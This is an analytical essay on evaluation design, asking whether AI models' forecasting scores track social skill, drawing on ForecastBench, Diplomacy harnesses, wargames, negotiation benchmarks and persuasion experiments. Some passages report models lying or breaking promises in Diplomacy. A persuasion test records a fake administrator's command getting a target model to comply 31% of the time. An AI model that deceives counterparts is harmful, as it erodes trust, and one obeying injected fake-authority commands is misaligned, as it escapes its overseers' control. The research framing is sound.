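As of August 2026, the market price on the day forecasts were due had an average Brier score of 0.0769, equivalent to an index of 72.3. The price in the prompt was ten days older, and a system that copied it would have a Brier score of about 0.0845 and an index of 70.9. Superforecasters had an index of 75.6 and Cassi had 76.6. Of the 273 entries on the tournament leaderboard, 204 (three quarters) had an index of 70.9 or lower and would have done at least as well by copying the price in the prompt.

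The institute also ran its own baseline models on the same questions, with and without the market price. They typically scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than answering 0.5 every time. Most of their gain over answering 0.5 therefore comes from the price, and they would have scored higher by copying it exactly.

Dominus then tested 527 forecasters individually. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better. Without the correction, Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) both beat the market. Dominus argues that leaving these two uncorrected is fair because other people had singled them out beforehand.

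The count of 442 may be slightly too high. Dominus describes the benchmark as the price forecasters were shown, but the test uses adjusted scores, which are measured against the more recent price from the due date. Some of the 442 might not be significantly worse than the price they were shown. The copier line allows for this difference, so it is the better guide.

According to Dominus, the institute replies that tournament systems have tools and can look up current information, so the price on the due date is the right standard for them. That standard is sensible for testing whether a system adds anything to the market. Dominus also acknowledges that the institute disclosed the copying problem first, and objects mainly to how others use the scores.

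For this test, the evaluator has to withhold market prices from the models, because comparing their scores with the market's afterwards does not correct for copying. If ten models answer the same questions, subtracting the market's error takes the same amount off each model's Brier score, so the ranking and the correlation with negotiation scores stay the same.

Removing the market's forecast from the prompt may not be enough. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market. We want questions like these because a small committee decides the outcome. But in explaining one forecast, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers", so its accuracy is weak evidence that it understood the committee.

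### A score that fits the claim

A better score would come from testing each model alone, in the same harness and without access to market prices, on questions that depend on what identifiable people or organisations decide. The evaluator should score other questions separately as a comparison.

Metaculus' *FutureEval* describes a leaderboard that comes close to the first two requirements, because it runs major models with a fixed prompt. Each model receives a news summary, and Metaculus averages five forecasts per question. This is a good starting point, but a more neutral prompt would be safer. The current one has the model consider the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer, but not what the people involved want. It also includes a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. These instructions are probably good for accuracy, but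 they could push every model towards base rates and hide differences in social modelling.

The harness should also stop models from simulating the parties to a dispute, because simulation would make the forecasting score depend partly on the models' negotiating skill. An evaluator can allow simulation in a separate run.

**Information.** The models need recent news. ForecastBench's baseline models did so badly without news or betting-market prices that their scores may differ too little to rank them. All the models should get the same articles, collected on the same day, with betting-market prices and crowd forecasts removed. Letting each model search would mix forecasting with search skill and make prices much harder to keep out.

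**Social and non-social questions.** Two questions that Metaculus gives as typical of its spring tournament illustrate the difference. Whether OpenAI would file to list its shares before 15 March 2026 is a social question, because a few executives and directors decide it and a forecaster can consider what they want and what is holding them back. How many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter is a non-social question. Tesla's managers influence the number, but no one decides it, and past deliveries are a good guide.

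A social question is one that a named person, committee, government or organisation could settle by making a decision. A non-social question depends on a physical process or on a total that no one controls, such as rainfall or a share index. Elections, casualty counts and protest numbers fall in between, and the simplest approach is to exclude them. Two people should label the questions independently before seeing any forecasts. Topic labels are not a substitute, because "geopolitics" would include both a president's decision to sign a treaty and a monthly count of protests.

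The two sets should be about equally difficult and cover similar lengths of time. Otherwise, a model might look better on social questions just because they were easier. An evaluator can use market prices to match difficulty, as long as only the evaluator sees them. The evaluator can drop questions priced near 0 or 1 and balance the rest, so that each set has similar numbers of questions priced around 0.2, 0.5 and so on.

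There is some reason to expect a difference between the sets. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He has since changed his mind, though he works with an AI forecasting company. His view concerns the best systems, and individual models may still differ a lot.

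The comparison set matters because forecasting scores also correlate with general capability. If negotiation scores correlate as strongly with accuracy in forecasting rainfall as with accuracy in forecasting cabinet decisions, the correlation is unlikely to come from understanding people.

**Conditional questions** should have their own score, because a low score on them might reflect trouble with the format. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, written after conversations at the Forecasting Research Institute in late 2026, reports that about a year earlier AI systems did significantly worse on these questions, apparently because they misunderstood the idea.

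The plain Brier score is safer than the Brier Index. The index does not always reward honest probabilities. The institute first said that it did, as the Brier score does, but corrected the claim in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (2026). On a single question, a model that assigns an event a probability of 0.6 has an expected index of 52 if it reports 0.6 and 60 if it reports 1. The published index also shifts when the pool of questions changes. Dominus shows that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts and adjusted score had not changed. Anyone who combines index values from different dates could mistake such a shift for a real difference.

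### Two models with the same overall score

In this invented example, two models each answer three social and three non-social questions. The last two columns give the squared errors.

| Question | Outcome | Forecast, A | Forecast, B | Error, A | Error, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the central bank's committee cut rates in June? | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Will the prime minister call an early election by 30 June? | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
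| Will the company file to list its shares by 30 June? | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Will June be the warmest on record? | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Will the river reach flood level by 30 June? | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Will the volcano erupt by 30 June? | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

Both models have an overall Brier score of 0.123 (0.74 / 6), so a leaderboard would show a tie. On the social questions, A scores 0.057 and B scores 0.190. On the non-social questions, these scores are reversed. If A turned out to be the better negotiator, the social score would have predicted this, but the overall score would not. If B were the better negotiator, that would be weak evidence against the claim that forecasting and negotiation both depend on an ability to model people.

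A real test needs far more than six questions. Metaculus ranked its fixed-prompt bots on about 300 questions. The top bot, using GPT-5.1, averaged 11.3 points (95% interval 7.2 to 15.5), and the twelfth averaged 5.9 (1.8 to 10.0). These intervals overlap, so the order of the models in between is very uncertain.

The pace of progress gives a rough idea of how many questions are needed. Bastani and colleagues estimate that the best models improved on ForecastBench by 0.015 Brier points over one year. Suppose, for illustration, that the difference between two models' squared errors has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions. For a gap of 0.015 to be twice its standard error, the standard error must be 0.0075, which requires (0.15 / 0.0075)² = 400 questions. The test would therefore need 400 social questions and another 400 for comparison. A test with only 100 of each should include models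 whose abilities differ widely.

An evaluator could first try the split on existing forecasts. ForecastBench publishes its forecasts question by question, and Dominus's analysis drew on 423,396 forecasts of resolved market questions. The evaluator could label those questions as social or non-social and compute a Brier score on each group for every baseline model that answered without the market price. Those models had no news either, so most scores will probably be poor, and many of the models are now old. But the evaluator would learn how many of the questions are social and whether models rank differently on the two groups.

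## Choosing scores from Diplomacy and wargames

A model can win at Diplomacy mainly by placing its armies well, so an evaluator needs to know how much of a win comes from dealing with the other players. Overall forecasting scores have a similar problem, because questions about rainfall and share prices can outweigh the few that depend on understanding people. Wargames pose a more basic problem, because many wargame studies don't measure success at all.

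### How Diplomacy works

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player who holds 18 wins. Each power starts with three, except Russia, which starts with four. Players can keep only as many armies and fleets as they have centres, so early gains tend to lead to further gains. Around half of games end in a draw, so the number of centres is a more informative score than wins alone.

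In each turn the players first talk, publicly or privately, and then secretly write an order for every unit. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit. All units are equally strong, so an attack needs support to dislodge a defender. If a French army in Burgundy attacks a German army in Munich without support, the attack fails. If an Italian army in Tyrolia supports the attack, France has two units against one and takes Munich. The French player has to talk Italy into helping, and because promises aren't binding, the Italian player has to judge whether France will attack Italy next.

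### A harness for ordinary language models

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harness that lets any language model play full-press Diplomacy without special training. The harness describes the board in text, lists the legal moves, and points out details such as the nearest enemy units. For each player, it also stores a private diary and a rating of every other power, from enemy to ally.

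The model under test always plays France. Six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open-weight model from Mistral AI, play the other powers, and there are three rounds of messages before each set of orders. Each model plays 20 games, which stop at the end of 1925 if nobody has won. The score for a game is:

Game score = last year alive + supply centres + (final year − year of victory, for a winner)

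The published averages fit this formula only if years count from 1900, so that 1925 is 25. A model that survives to the end with 10 centres scores 25 + 10 = 35. One that wins in 1915 with 18 centres scores 25 + 18 + (25 − 15) = 53. The worst of the twelve models listed, Gemma-3-12b, averaged 29.4, which is what France would score if it survived with four or five centres. So most of the difference between models probably comes from how far and how fast France expands.

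The best model, o3, averaged 41.2 with a margin of error of 3.1. Five others were within about three points of it, with margins from 2.5 to 3.7. These margins appear to be 95% intervals, because treating them that way reproduces a p value that Duffy and colleagues report. The twelve averages have a variance of 17.7. If the margins are 95% intervals, noise accounts for about 1.4 of that, so the reliability is 1 − 1.4 / 17.7, or about 0.92. The top six averages have a variance of only 1.3, less than the 2.2 or so that noise alone should produce, so their reliability is effectively zero.

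So the harness can distinguish strong models from weak ones, but 20 games are too few to rank the strong ones. The best models' scores have a standard deviation of about 7 points between games. Each model would need to play about 2 × 7² / 1.5² = 44 games for a true gap of 3 points to be twice its standard error. Twenty games cost $250 for o3 and $15 for Mistral-Small, so 44 games would be affordable.

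### Invalid orders and the effect of the prompt

The game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders. If a retry also fails, the harness makes the unit hold. Most models gave more invalid orders as their armies grew, although the increase was small for o3. A model can therefore lose ground because it can't keep track of its units or write orders correctly, even if it understands the other players well. If a forecasting test penalises the same weakness, any agreement between the two scores may be a method effect.

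The wording of the prompt matters even more. With the plain prompts, 58.9% of Mistral-Small's orders were holds, which mostly waste turns. Duffy and colleagues wrote a series of more aggressive prompts, the last of which included the line "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE. MOVES = VICTORY", and the figure fell to 24.1%. Devstral-Small, playing France, won 9 games out of 10 with the most aggressive prompt, compared with 3 out of 10 with the plain one. A difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.02, Fisher's exact test).

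With the new prompt, Devstral-Small attacked more readily but presumably understood its opponents no better. The benchmark uses the plain prompts because Duffy and colleagues wanted to see how models play by default. That aim is sensible, but default caution makes the scores harder to compare with forecasting ability. An evaluator could give every model the same basic tactical advice, then check whether the ranking is similar without it.

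### How much of a win is social skill?

Playing the same game with and without messages should help answer this. With messages, o3 beat Kimi-K2, the second-best model, by only 0.65 points (p = 0.79), but without messages it won by 3.1 points (p = 0.021). Other players stayed on good terms with o3 even as its army grew, and Duffy and colleagues suggest that these friendships held it back by making it reluctant to take territory from allies. If they are right, being good at relationships can lower a model's score.

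Kimi-K2 may also have gained more from talking. In one game, it played France and demanded that Italy withdraw two armies, then invaded even though Italy did everything it asked. A full-press score also rewards that kind of social skill.

The difference between the two results could easily be chance. Based on the p values, o3's lead has a standard error of about 2.5 points with messages and 1.3 without. The lead changed by 2.45 points, and the standard error of that change is about 2.8, so we can't conclude that messages hurt o3 or helped Kimi-K2.

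Older evidence from Cicero supports the same point about wins more strongly. Cicero, a Diplomacy system that Meta presented in 2022, combines a language model with a separate program for planning moves. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 games in which people filled 69 seats and copies of Cicero filled the other 99. Cicero won 20 games, when it would have been expected to win about 14 if all the players had been equally good.

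To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues had people enter their planned orders before they started talking. An attempt counted as successful if the recipient then ordered a suggested move that was not in their plan. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, while Cicero, though the better player, succeeded in 10.9%. Distrust may explain some of this gap. The players knew the game included bots and became quite good at spotting them. They marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from people, even though Cicero broke its commitments less often than people did.

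Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, in which three copies could send messages and four could not. The most useful kind of message added 0.2 more supply centres than random messages did (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres (2.0 to 3.6). An evaluator who assigns powers at random could therefore easily credit a model for results that came from the power it played. Having every model play France avoids this, but France is the easiest power to play, so success may depend less on finding allies than it would for Austria.

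Cicero's planner was a separate program from its language model, so its combination of strong tactics and weak persuasion may not appear in a general-purpose model. *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested six general-purpose models. Each played Russia against GPT-4-turbo, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o, which controlled two powers each. The table shows how many supply centres each tested model held at the end and how often other players accepted its proposals in a separate game.

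| Model | Centres, no messages | Centres, with messages | Proposals accepted | Faced a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 17 | 10 | 67% | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 | 16 | 42% | No |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 17 | 37% | Yes |
| o1-preview | 15 | 11 | 48% | No |
| GPT-4-turbo | 7 | 8 | 44% | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 5 | 41% | Yes |

The model o1 had the highest acceptance rate for its proposals but did much worse once it could negotiate. GPT-4o had the lowest acceptance rate but finished with the most centres. Yao and colleagues think intense social interaction disrupts the reasoning of models that otherwise plan well.

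Another explanation is that the models faced different opponents. All three models that did better with messages had a copy of themselves at the table, and none of the other three improved. Copies of a model may agree with one another more easily. Each condition also seems to have had only one game, so both explanations are guesses, and these numbers are too noisy to use in a correlation.

There is some evidence that how people negotiate in Diplomacy is related to how well they do. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label eight tactics, including discussing moves, building rapport and apologising, in the messages from about 4,000 games between people. All eight correlated with the number of supply centres a player gained that game year, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.24.

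Li, Ng and colleagues call these correlations strong, but a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation. Players who used more tactics also wrote much more, and a player who is doing well may have more to discuss. The study did not test whether models that use these tactics win more games. A count of tactics would therefore be a poor substitute for a success score.

### Separating the social part

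Since a single Diplomacy score mixes several skills, it is better to collect several scores from the same seat:

- **Passive opponents.** Yao and colleagues used a preliminary test in which a model plays France, nobody sends messages, and the other six powers never move or build. There is nobody to understand, so this score reflects how well the model handles the board.
- **No-press games.** With active opponents, the model also has to predict their orders. If two models do equally well against passive opponents, a difference here is more likely to come from prediction.
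- **Full-press games.** These add persuasion, trust and deception.
- **Changes of plan.** The harness can ask every player for its planned orders before the messages start, as in the Cicero study, and count how often the tested model changes them.

If the claim about political strategy is right, forecasting scores should correlate with no-press scores even among models that handle the board equally well. If forecasting scores correlate only with the passive score, that would suggest that forecasting and Diplomacy both draw on something like careful reasoning rather than social modelling.

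Evaluators can test persuasion without running whole games. Duffy and colleagues also replayed a single turn in which all the other powers considered Turkey an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to win them over by a given method, such as reasoning or lying. A replay uses about one-eightieth of the text of a full game, so an evaluator can run it many times. Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-R1 did best, while GPT-4.1-mini made little progress by ordinary means.

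The drawback is that Mistral-Small played every target, so a high score might mean only that a model has found the weak points of one small model. A fake administrator's command to obey worked 31% of the time and lying worked 11%, while appeals to reason and fairness rarely worked. The test also counted an attempt as a success if the relationship rating improved, even if no orders changed.

Evaluators will probably have to run new games to score current models, because the studies above tested models from 2025 or earlier. The code and game data for the Duffy and colleagues harness are public. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) uses 33,279 no-press games from the website webDiplomacy to test how well models predict the next position. Its rules engine can also work out what would have happened if a player had given different orders, so evaluators can use it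 to test players as well as forecasters.

### Wargames that measure disposition

Many wargame studies measure how a model behaves rather than how well it does, so they don't produce a success score. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put language models in charge of simulated nations and scored how far their actions escalated the conflict. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues compared models' choices in a simulated crisis with those of human experts.

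Escalation scores measure a disposition, meaning what a model tends to choose. Suppose two models face a border crisis and both think there is an 80% chance that the other side will back down if they mobilise troops. One mobilises, while the other decides that a 20% risk of war is too high and offers talks. Their escalation scores will be far apart even though their forecasts are identical. The claim that forecasting indicates political skill therefore does not imply any particular correlation between forecasting and escalation. A correlation in either direction would show whether better forecasters are more or less cautious, and would not be evidence for or against the claim.

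Agreement with experts doesn't measure success either. Nobody knows which choices would have worked in an invented crisis, so a model that disagrees with the experts might be choosing better or worse than they did. The experts could be wrong, since even the game theorists in Green's study were usually wrong about real conflicts.

How models play Diplomacy also reflects their dispositions, such as how willing they are to break promises. Duffy and colleagues used language models to judge how often players did so. Kimi-K2 and Gemini-2.5-Flash had similar average game scores (40.6 and 39.5), even though Kimi-K2 broke 51.2% of its promises and Gemini-2.5-Flash broke 35.2%.

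### What a usable wargame score needs

To score outcomes, the designer has to decide in advance what each result is worth to each side. In a dispute over an island, a government might gain 60 points for controlling the island and 30 for keeping its main ally, and lose 100 if there is a war. These weights affect which disposition scores best. If the penalty for war were only 10 points, the most aggressive model might rank first. The evaluator should tell the models the weights, so that they all pursue the same goal, and check whether other reasonable weights change the ranking. Some crisis simulations measure success, including Kenneth Payne's nuclear-crisis games.

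**Fixed opponents.** Scores are not comparable if one model plays mostly weak opponents and another mostly strong ones. Open-weight models make good opponents because the evaluator can keep the exact version and reuse it next year. A strong one is worth including. Kimi-K2 bullied Devstral-Small, but as Turkey against o3's Russia, it gave up Constantinople for a ceasefire and lost its last supply centre by autumn 1905. Duffy and colleagues picked these two games as illustrations, but the games suggest that success against a weak opponent may not carry over to a strong one.

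**Repeated runs.** *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) describes a war game with a clear winner, in which two models try to destroy each other's base. Each sees only part of the map, and they can exchange messages and offer ceasefires. Fifteen models played 54 matches, about seven each. A model that wins half its matches in the long run has a 23% chance of winning at least five out of seven, so a good record over seven matches is weak evidence of skill. Ricci therefore treats the ranking as preliminary.

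The messages in this game almost never led to a completed agreement, so a win is weak evidence of negotiating skill. Ricci also proposes using the rate of illegal actions to measure how well a model tracks the game, because about 58% of illegal actions came from mistakes about the state of the game or the hidden part of the map. This rate may be useful, but keeping track of a map is a different skill from working out what an opponent wants.

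**Swapped sides.** Few scenarios are perfectly balanced, and the players in Ricci's matches did not swap sides. Suppose the attacker wins 70% of games between equally good models. If two such models play ten games and one attacks in eight of them, it can expect 8 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.3 = 6.2 wins and its opponent 3.8. If each attacks five times, both can expect five wins.

### A checklist for game scores

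The Duffy and colleagues harness is the best starting point among the games described here, although an evaluator would have to add more games, a second set of opponents and the tests without messages. A game score belongs in the comparison with forecasting if it meets these conditions:

1. It measures success at a goal that the evaluator has explained to every model in the same words.
2. Every model faces the same versions of the same opponents, and none of them is a copy of the model under test.
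3. Every model plays the same side, or plays each side equally often.
4. Half of the games rank the models in much the same order as the other half does, even among the best models.
5. All the models use the same harness, and a reasonable change of prompt leaves the ranking largely intact.
6. The evaluator reports invalid moves separately, so that readers can see whether trouble with the format explains a low score.
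7. There are separate scores for games with messages, games without them and games against passive opponents.
8. The same model versions, with the same reasoning settings, also have forecasting scores.

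## Choosing scores from negotiation and persuasion tests

Negotiation and persuasion scores may depend more directly on understanding other people than Diplomacy scores do, because the tests don't involve moving armies. But they also depend on other skills. A negotiator has to calculate what a package of terms is worth, and a persuader can do well by producing a lot of facts. The ranking of models can also change with the measure, even in a simple negotiation over a price.

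### Four ways to score a bargain

A party's reservation value is what it can get by walking away. If a seller has another offer of £600, any price below £600 is worse than no deal. A party's surplus is the amount by which a deal beats its reservation value, and the joint gain is the sum of both parties' surpluses. The deal rate is the proportion of negotiations that end in agreement.

Suppose the seller will take no less than £600 and the buyer will pay no more than £1,000, so any deal creates a joint gain of £400. Two models each play the seller ten times against the same buyer. Model A closes nine deals at £800, and model B closes five at £900.

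| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Deal rate | 90% | 50% |
| Seller's share of the surplus in completed deals | 50% | 75% |
| Seller's average surplus, counting failures as zero | £180 | £150 |
| Average joint gain, counting failures as zero | £360 | £200 |

Model B earns more per deal, but model A earns more overall because B fails to reach a deal half the time. If B had closed seven deals, it would have averaged £210 and led overall too.

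When price is the only issue, joint gain adds no information beyond the deal rate. It is more useful with several issues, because the parties have to find trades like the recruiter and candidate's exchange of bonus for vacation. Joint gain is therefore probably the negotiation measure closest to social modelling. The share of the surplus depends more on disposition, because an agreeable model may accept £800 even if it has correctly guessed that the buyer would pay £1,000.

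### PieArena

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) adapted scenarios from an MBA negotiation course and collected more than 25,000 transcripts of models bargaining. Two parties with private instructions exchange messages for up to six rounds, and a fixed formula turns the final terms into payoffs.

Thirteen models negotiated with one another in three scenarios. In Twisted Tree, a homeowner and a contractor haggle over the price of clearing storm debris. In Top Talent, a recruiter and a candidate settle seven terms of a senior marketing job. In Z-lab, an inventor licenses a health compound to a company for an upfront payment plus a bonus if regulators approve it. The inventor is more optimistic about approval than the company, so both sides can gain by moving money from the upfront payment to the bonus. If the inventor puts the chance of approval at 60% and the company at 20% (invented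 figures), a $10 million bonus is worth $6 million to the inventor but costs the company only $2 million in expectation. The instructions supply the probabilities, so Z-lab tests a model's ability to use a forecast without testing its ability to make one.

Each pair of models played each scenario six times in each role, and they took turns to speak first. Zhu and colleagues then estimated every model's skill from the difference between the two sides' shares of the surplus:

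Expected difference = tanh(½ × (skill of A − skill of B + first-speaker effect + role effect))

The tanh function keeps the expected difference between −1 and 1. If A is 0.2 ahead in skill and the other effects are zero, the expected difference is about 0.1, or a 55% to 45% split. The role effect accounts for scenarios that favour one side.

GPT-5 came first overall, but the ranking depends heavily on the kind of bargaining. This table shows five of the thirteen models. The joint gain comes from another scenario, SnyderMed, in which each model bargained with a copy of itself over six terms of a consulting job.

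| Model | Rank, several issues | Rank, price only | Joint gain, % of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 1 | 96 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 2 | 7 | 95 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 11 | 80 |
| o4-mini-high | 13 | 8 | 78 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 9 | 5 | 75 |

Across all thirteen models, the two rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.26, though with so few models the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.7. At least some of the disagreement is real, because Claude Opus 4.5 was significantly better than Gemini-2.5-Flash when negotiating several issues and significantly worse when negotiating only a price. Joint gain has a correlation of 0.42 with each ranking. If negotiation scores agree this weakly, a single scenario is a poor basis for deciding whether models that forecast well also negotiate well.

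The rankings also seem to exclude failed negotiations. Averaged across models, the mean share of the surplus is almost exactly 50%, but it would be about 46% if failures counted as zero. Gemini-2.5-Flash has a slightly higher average share than GPT-4.1 (48.9% against 48.1%), but it reached a deal in 84% of its negotiations, against 96% for GPT-4.1. Multiplying share by deal rate puts GPT-4.1 ahead, by 46% to 41%.

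Anyone who reuses the published skill estimates should also check their scale, because those for models in the basic harness appear to be a hundred times too small to match the shares of the surplus. This does not affect the ranking, but it would distort a comparison with the estimates from PieArena's second harness.

That second harness has the model privately list the other side's offers, priorities and limits, then plan its next message. In SnyderMed, it significantly raised the joint gain of six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 (from 80% to 90% of the maximum), but made no detectable difference to GPT-5. This may be because the weaker models can work out what the other side wants but often don't unless prompted, though the planning step alone might have produced the improvement.

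Arithmetic also affects negotiation scores. After negotiations over several issues, GPT-5.2 always calculated its own payoff correctly, while GPT-4.1 did so 5% of the time. A model that can't work out what a deal is worth to it will struggle to find good trades, however well it understands the other side.

### Human and AI counterparts

Zhu and colleagues also had 23 pairs of MBA students play SnyderMed. The students averaged 87% of the maximum joint gain. In the basic harness, three models (GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Grok-4) did significantly better than the students, and six did significantly worse.

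Only GPT-5 negotiated against people, who were students. In a property sale where price was the only issue, it took 60% of the surplus on average, but part of its lead may come from always playing the buyer. In the Top Talent negotiation, the students had just been coached in this kind of bargaining. They took 54% and GPT-5 took 46%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.27).

With the second harness, which it used in Top Talent, GPT-5 averaged 60% against other models across the three scenarios. The comparison is imperfect because the mix of scenarios differs, but it suggests that success against models may overstate success against people. AI counterparts are still the practical choice for ranking many models, but a smaller set of games with human counterparts would show whether the ranking also holds against people.

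### What the Scoreable Games reproduction found

In the Scoreable Games benchmark (Abdelnabi et al., 2024), six parties negotiate five issues in a construction project. Each party has secret scores for the options and a minimum total it will accept. A final deal succeeds if at least five parties reach their minimum, including the two that hold a veto. The same model plays all six parties, so the deal rate is a score for a group of copies.

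Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, ran three models on every game, twenty times each. They wrote a simple rule as a baseline. Each party takes the proposed deal and changes it in its own favor, one issue at a time in random order, until the deal reaches that party's minimum. The table gives the percentage of successful deals.

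| Game | GPT-4o mini | Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-72B | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 55 | 80 | 85 | 63 |
| Game 1 | 35 | 25 | 80 | 79 |
| Game 2 | 15 | 40 | 30 | 68 |
| Game 3 | 55 | 0 | 80 | 83 |

Mistral-Small beat GPT-4o mini by 25 points in the base game but lost to it by 55 points in game 3. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues write that game 1 was hardest for Mistral-Small, but their results show that it did worst in game 3, where it never reached an acceptable deal. They conclude that the benchmark does not allow an objective comparison of models, and the change in ranking between games supports that conclusion.

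The simple rule's results are an even stronger reason to doubt that the benchmark tests social modelling. The rule ignores what the other parties want, yet it beat GPT-4o mini in all four games and every model in games 2 and 3. A model could therefore do well on the benchmark without understanding the other parties.

Carrasco Pollo and colleagues also removed steps from the prompt, and their results show how much an evaluator's conclusion can depend on which prompt they test. When they removed only the step that asks the model to consider the other parties' preferences, GPT-4o mini's success rate fell from 60% to 5%, but when they removed every optional step, it was 65%. Averaged over all the combinations they tried, GPT-4o mini succeeded 52.5% of the time with that step and 42.5% without it, while Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 86% of the time with it and 88% without it.

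Some of the original scores came from faults in the software. When a model left out the markers around its public answer, the program showed the model's private notes to the other parties, and the benchmark counted this as the model leaking secrets. Formatting mistakes can therefore cause method effects here too.

### How persuasion experiments work

In a typical persuasion experiment, people rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, have a conversation, and rate it again. Some of them, chosen at random, talk to a persuader, such as an AI model, while a control group talks about something else. Suppose agreement rises by 13 points among people who talked to the model and by 3 points in the control group. The persuasive effect is 10 points, because agreement would have risen by about 3 points without any persuasion.

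Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used this design to compare AI models with several groups of people. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The first three experiments concerned ten UK policies, with these results:

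| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three later returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement was not significant, and they were still 4.1 points behind the AI.

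The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

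The comparison is mostly fair, but it covers only typed conversation between strangers, and the interface stopped people from pasting prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. It shows that AI models are very good at this task but, like the comparison with superforecasters, shows little about how models differ.

### What makes one model more persuasive than another

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same group, is more useful here because it tested 19 models on 76,977 people. Among open models with identical later training, a tenfold increase in the computing power used for initial training raised the persuasive effect by 1.8 points. Among models that developers had trained further in their own ways, the increase was only 0.3 points and could have been zero. GPT-4o from March 2025 had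 an effect of 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for the much larger GPT-4.5 and 8.6 for GPT-4o from August 2024. So among frontier models, persuasiveness may follow general capability less closely than many other scores do.

Training and prompting also made models more persuasive. The researchers trained a separate model to predict how much a reply would change the listener's view, and used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies. Choosing replies this way added 2.3 points for open models and 0.6 for developers' models. A prompt to use facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6.

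The common factor in these methods was the number of checkable factual claims the models made. Differences in that number explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the experimental conditions, and 75% among developers' models. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

The study with the debaters supports this explanation. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

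### Does persuasion require modelling the listener?

The most direct evidence suggests that a model's persuasiveness depends little on tailoring its arguments to the listener. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models information about the listener, such as their initial opinion and their written reasons for it, and trained others on personal data. Personalisation increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point.

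Prompts that focused on the listener did poorly too. The model was less persuasive when told to recast its argument in terms of the listener's moral values than when simply told to be as persuasive as possible. The same was true when it was told to use deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens without judging and invites people to talk about their own experiences. Human persuaders who said they had relied on stories, the listener's values or open questions did no better than those who said they had relied on facts.

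But the personalisation result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experiment measured the value of giving the model information about the listener in advance. A model may not need that information if it can learn about the person during the conversation and respond well to what they say. The conversations lasted seven turns on average, which gives a model time to learn a lot. They were 2.9 to 3.6 points more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, which could be because the model responded to the listener or because a conversation has room for more facts.

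The debaters' results are weak evidence that choosing the right argument matters. After coaching, they made about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% rise, which puts their total between four and five. The slowed-down AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. The debaters may have picked claims that suited the listener, or just explained them better.

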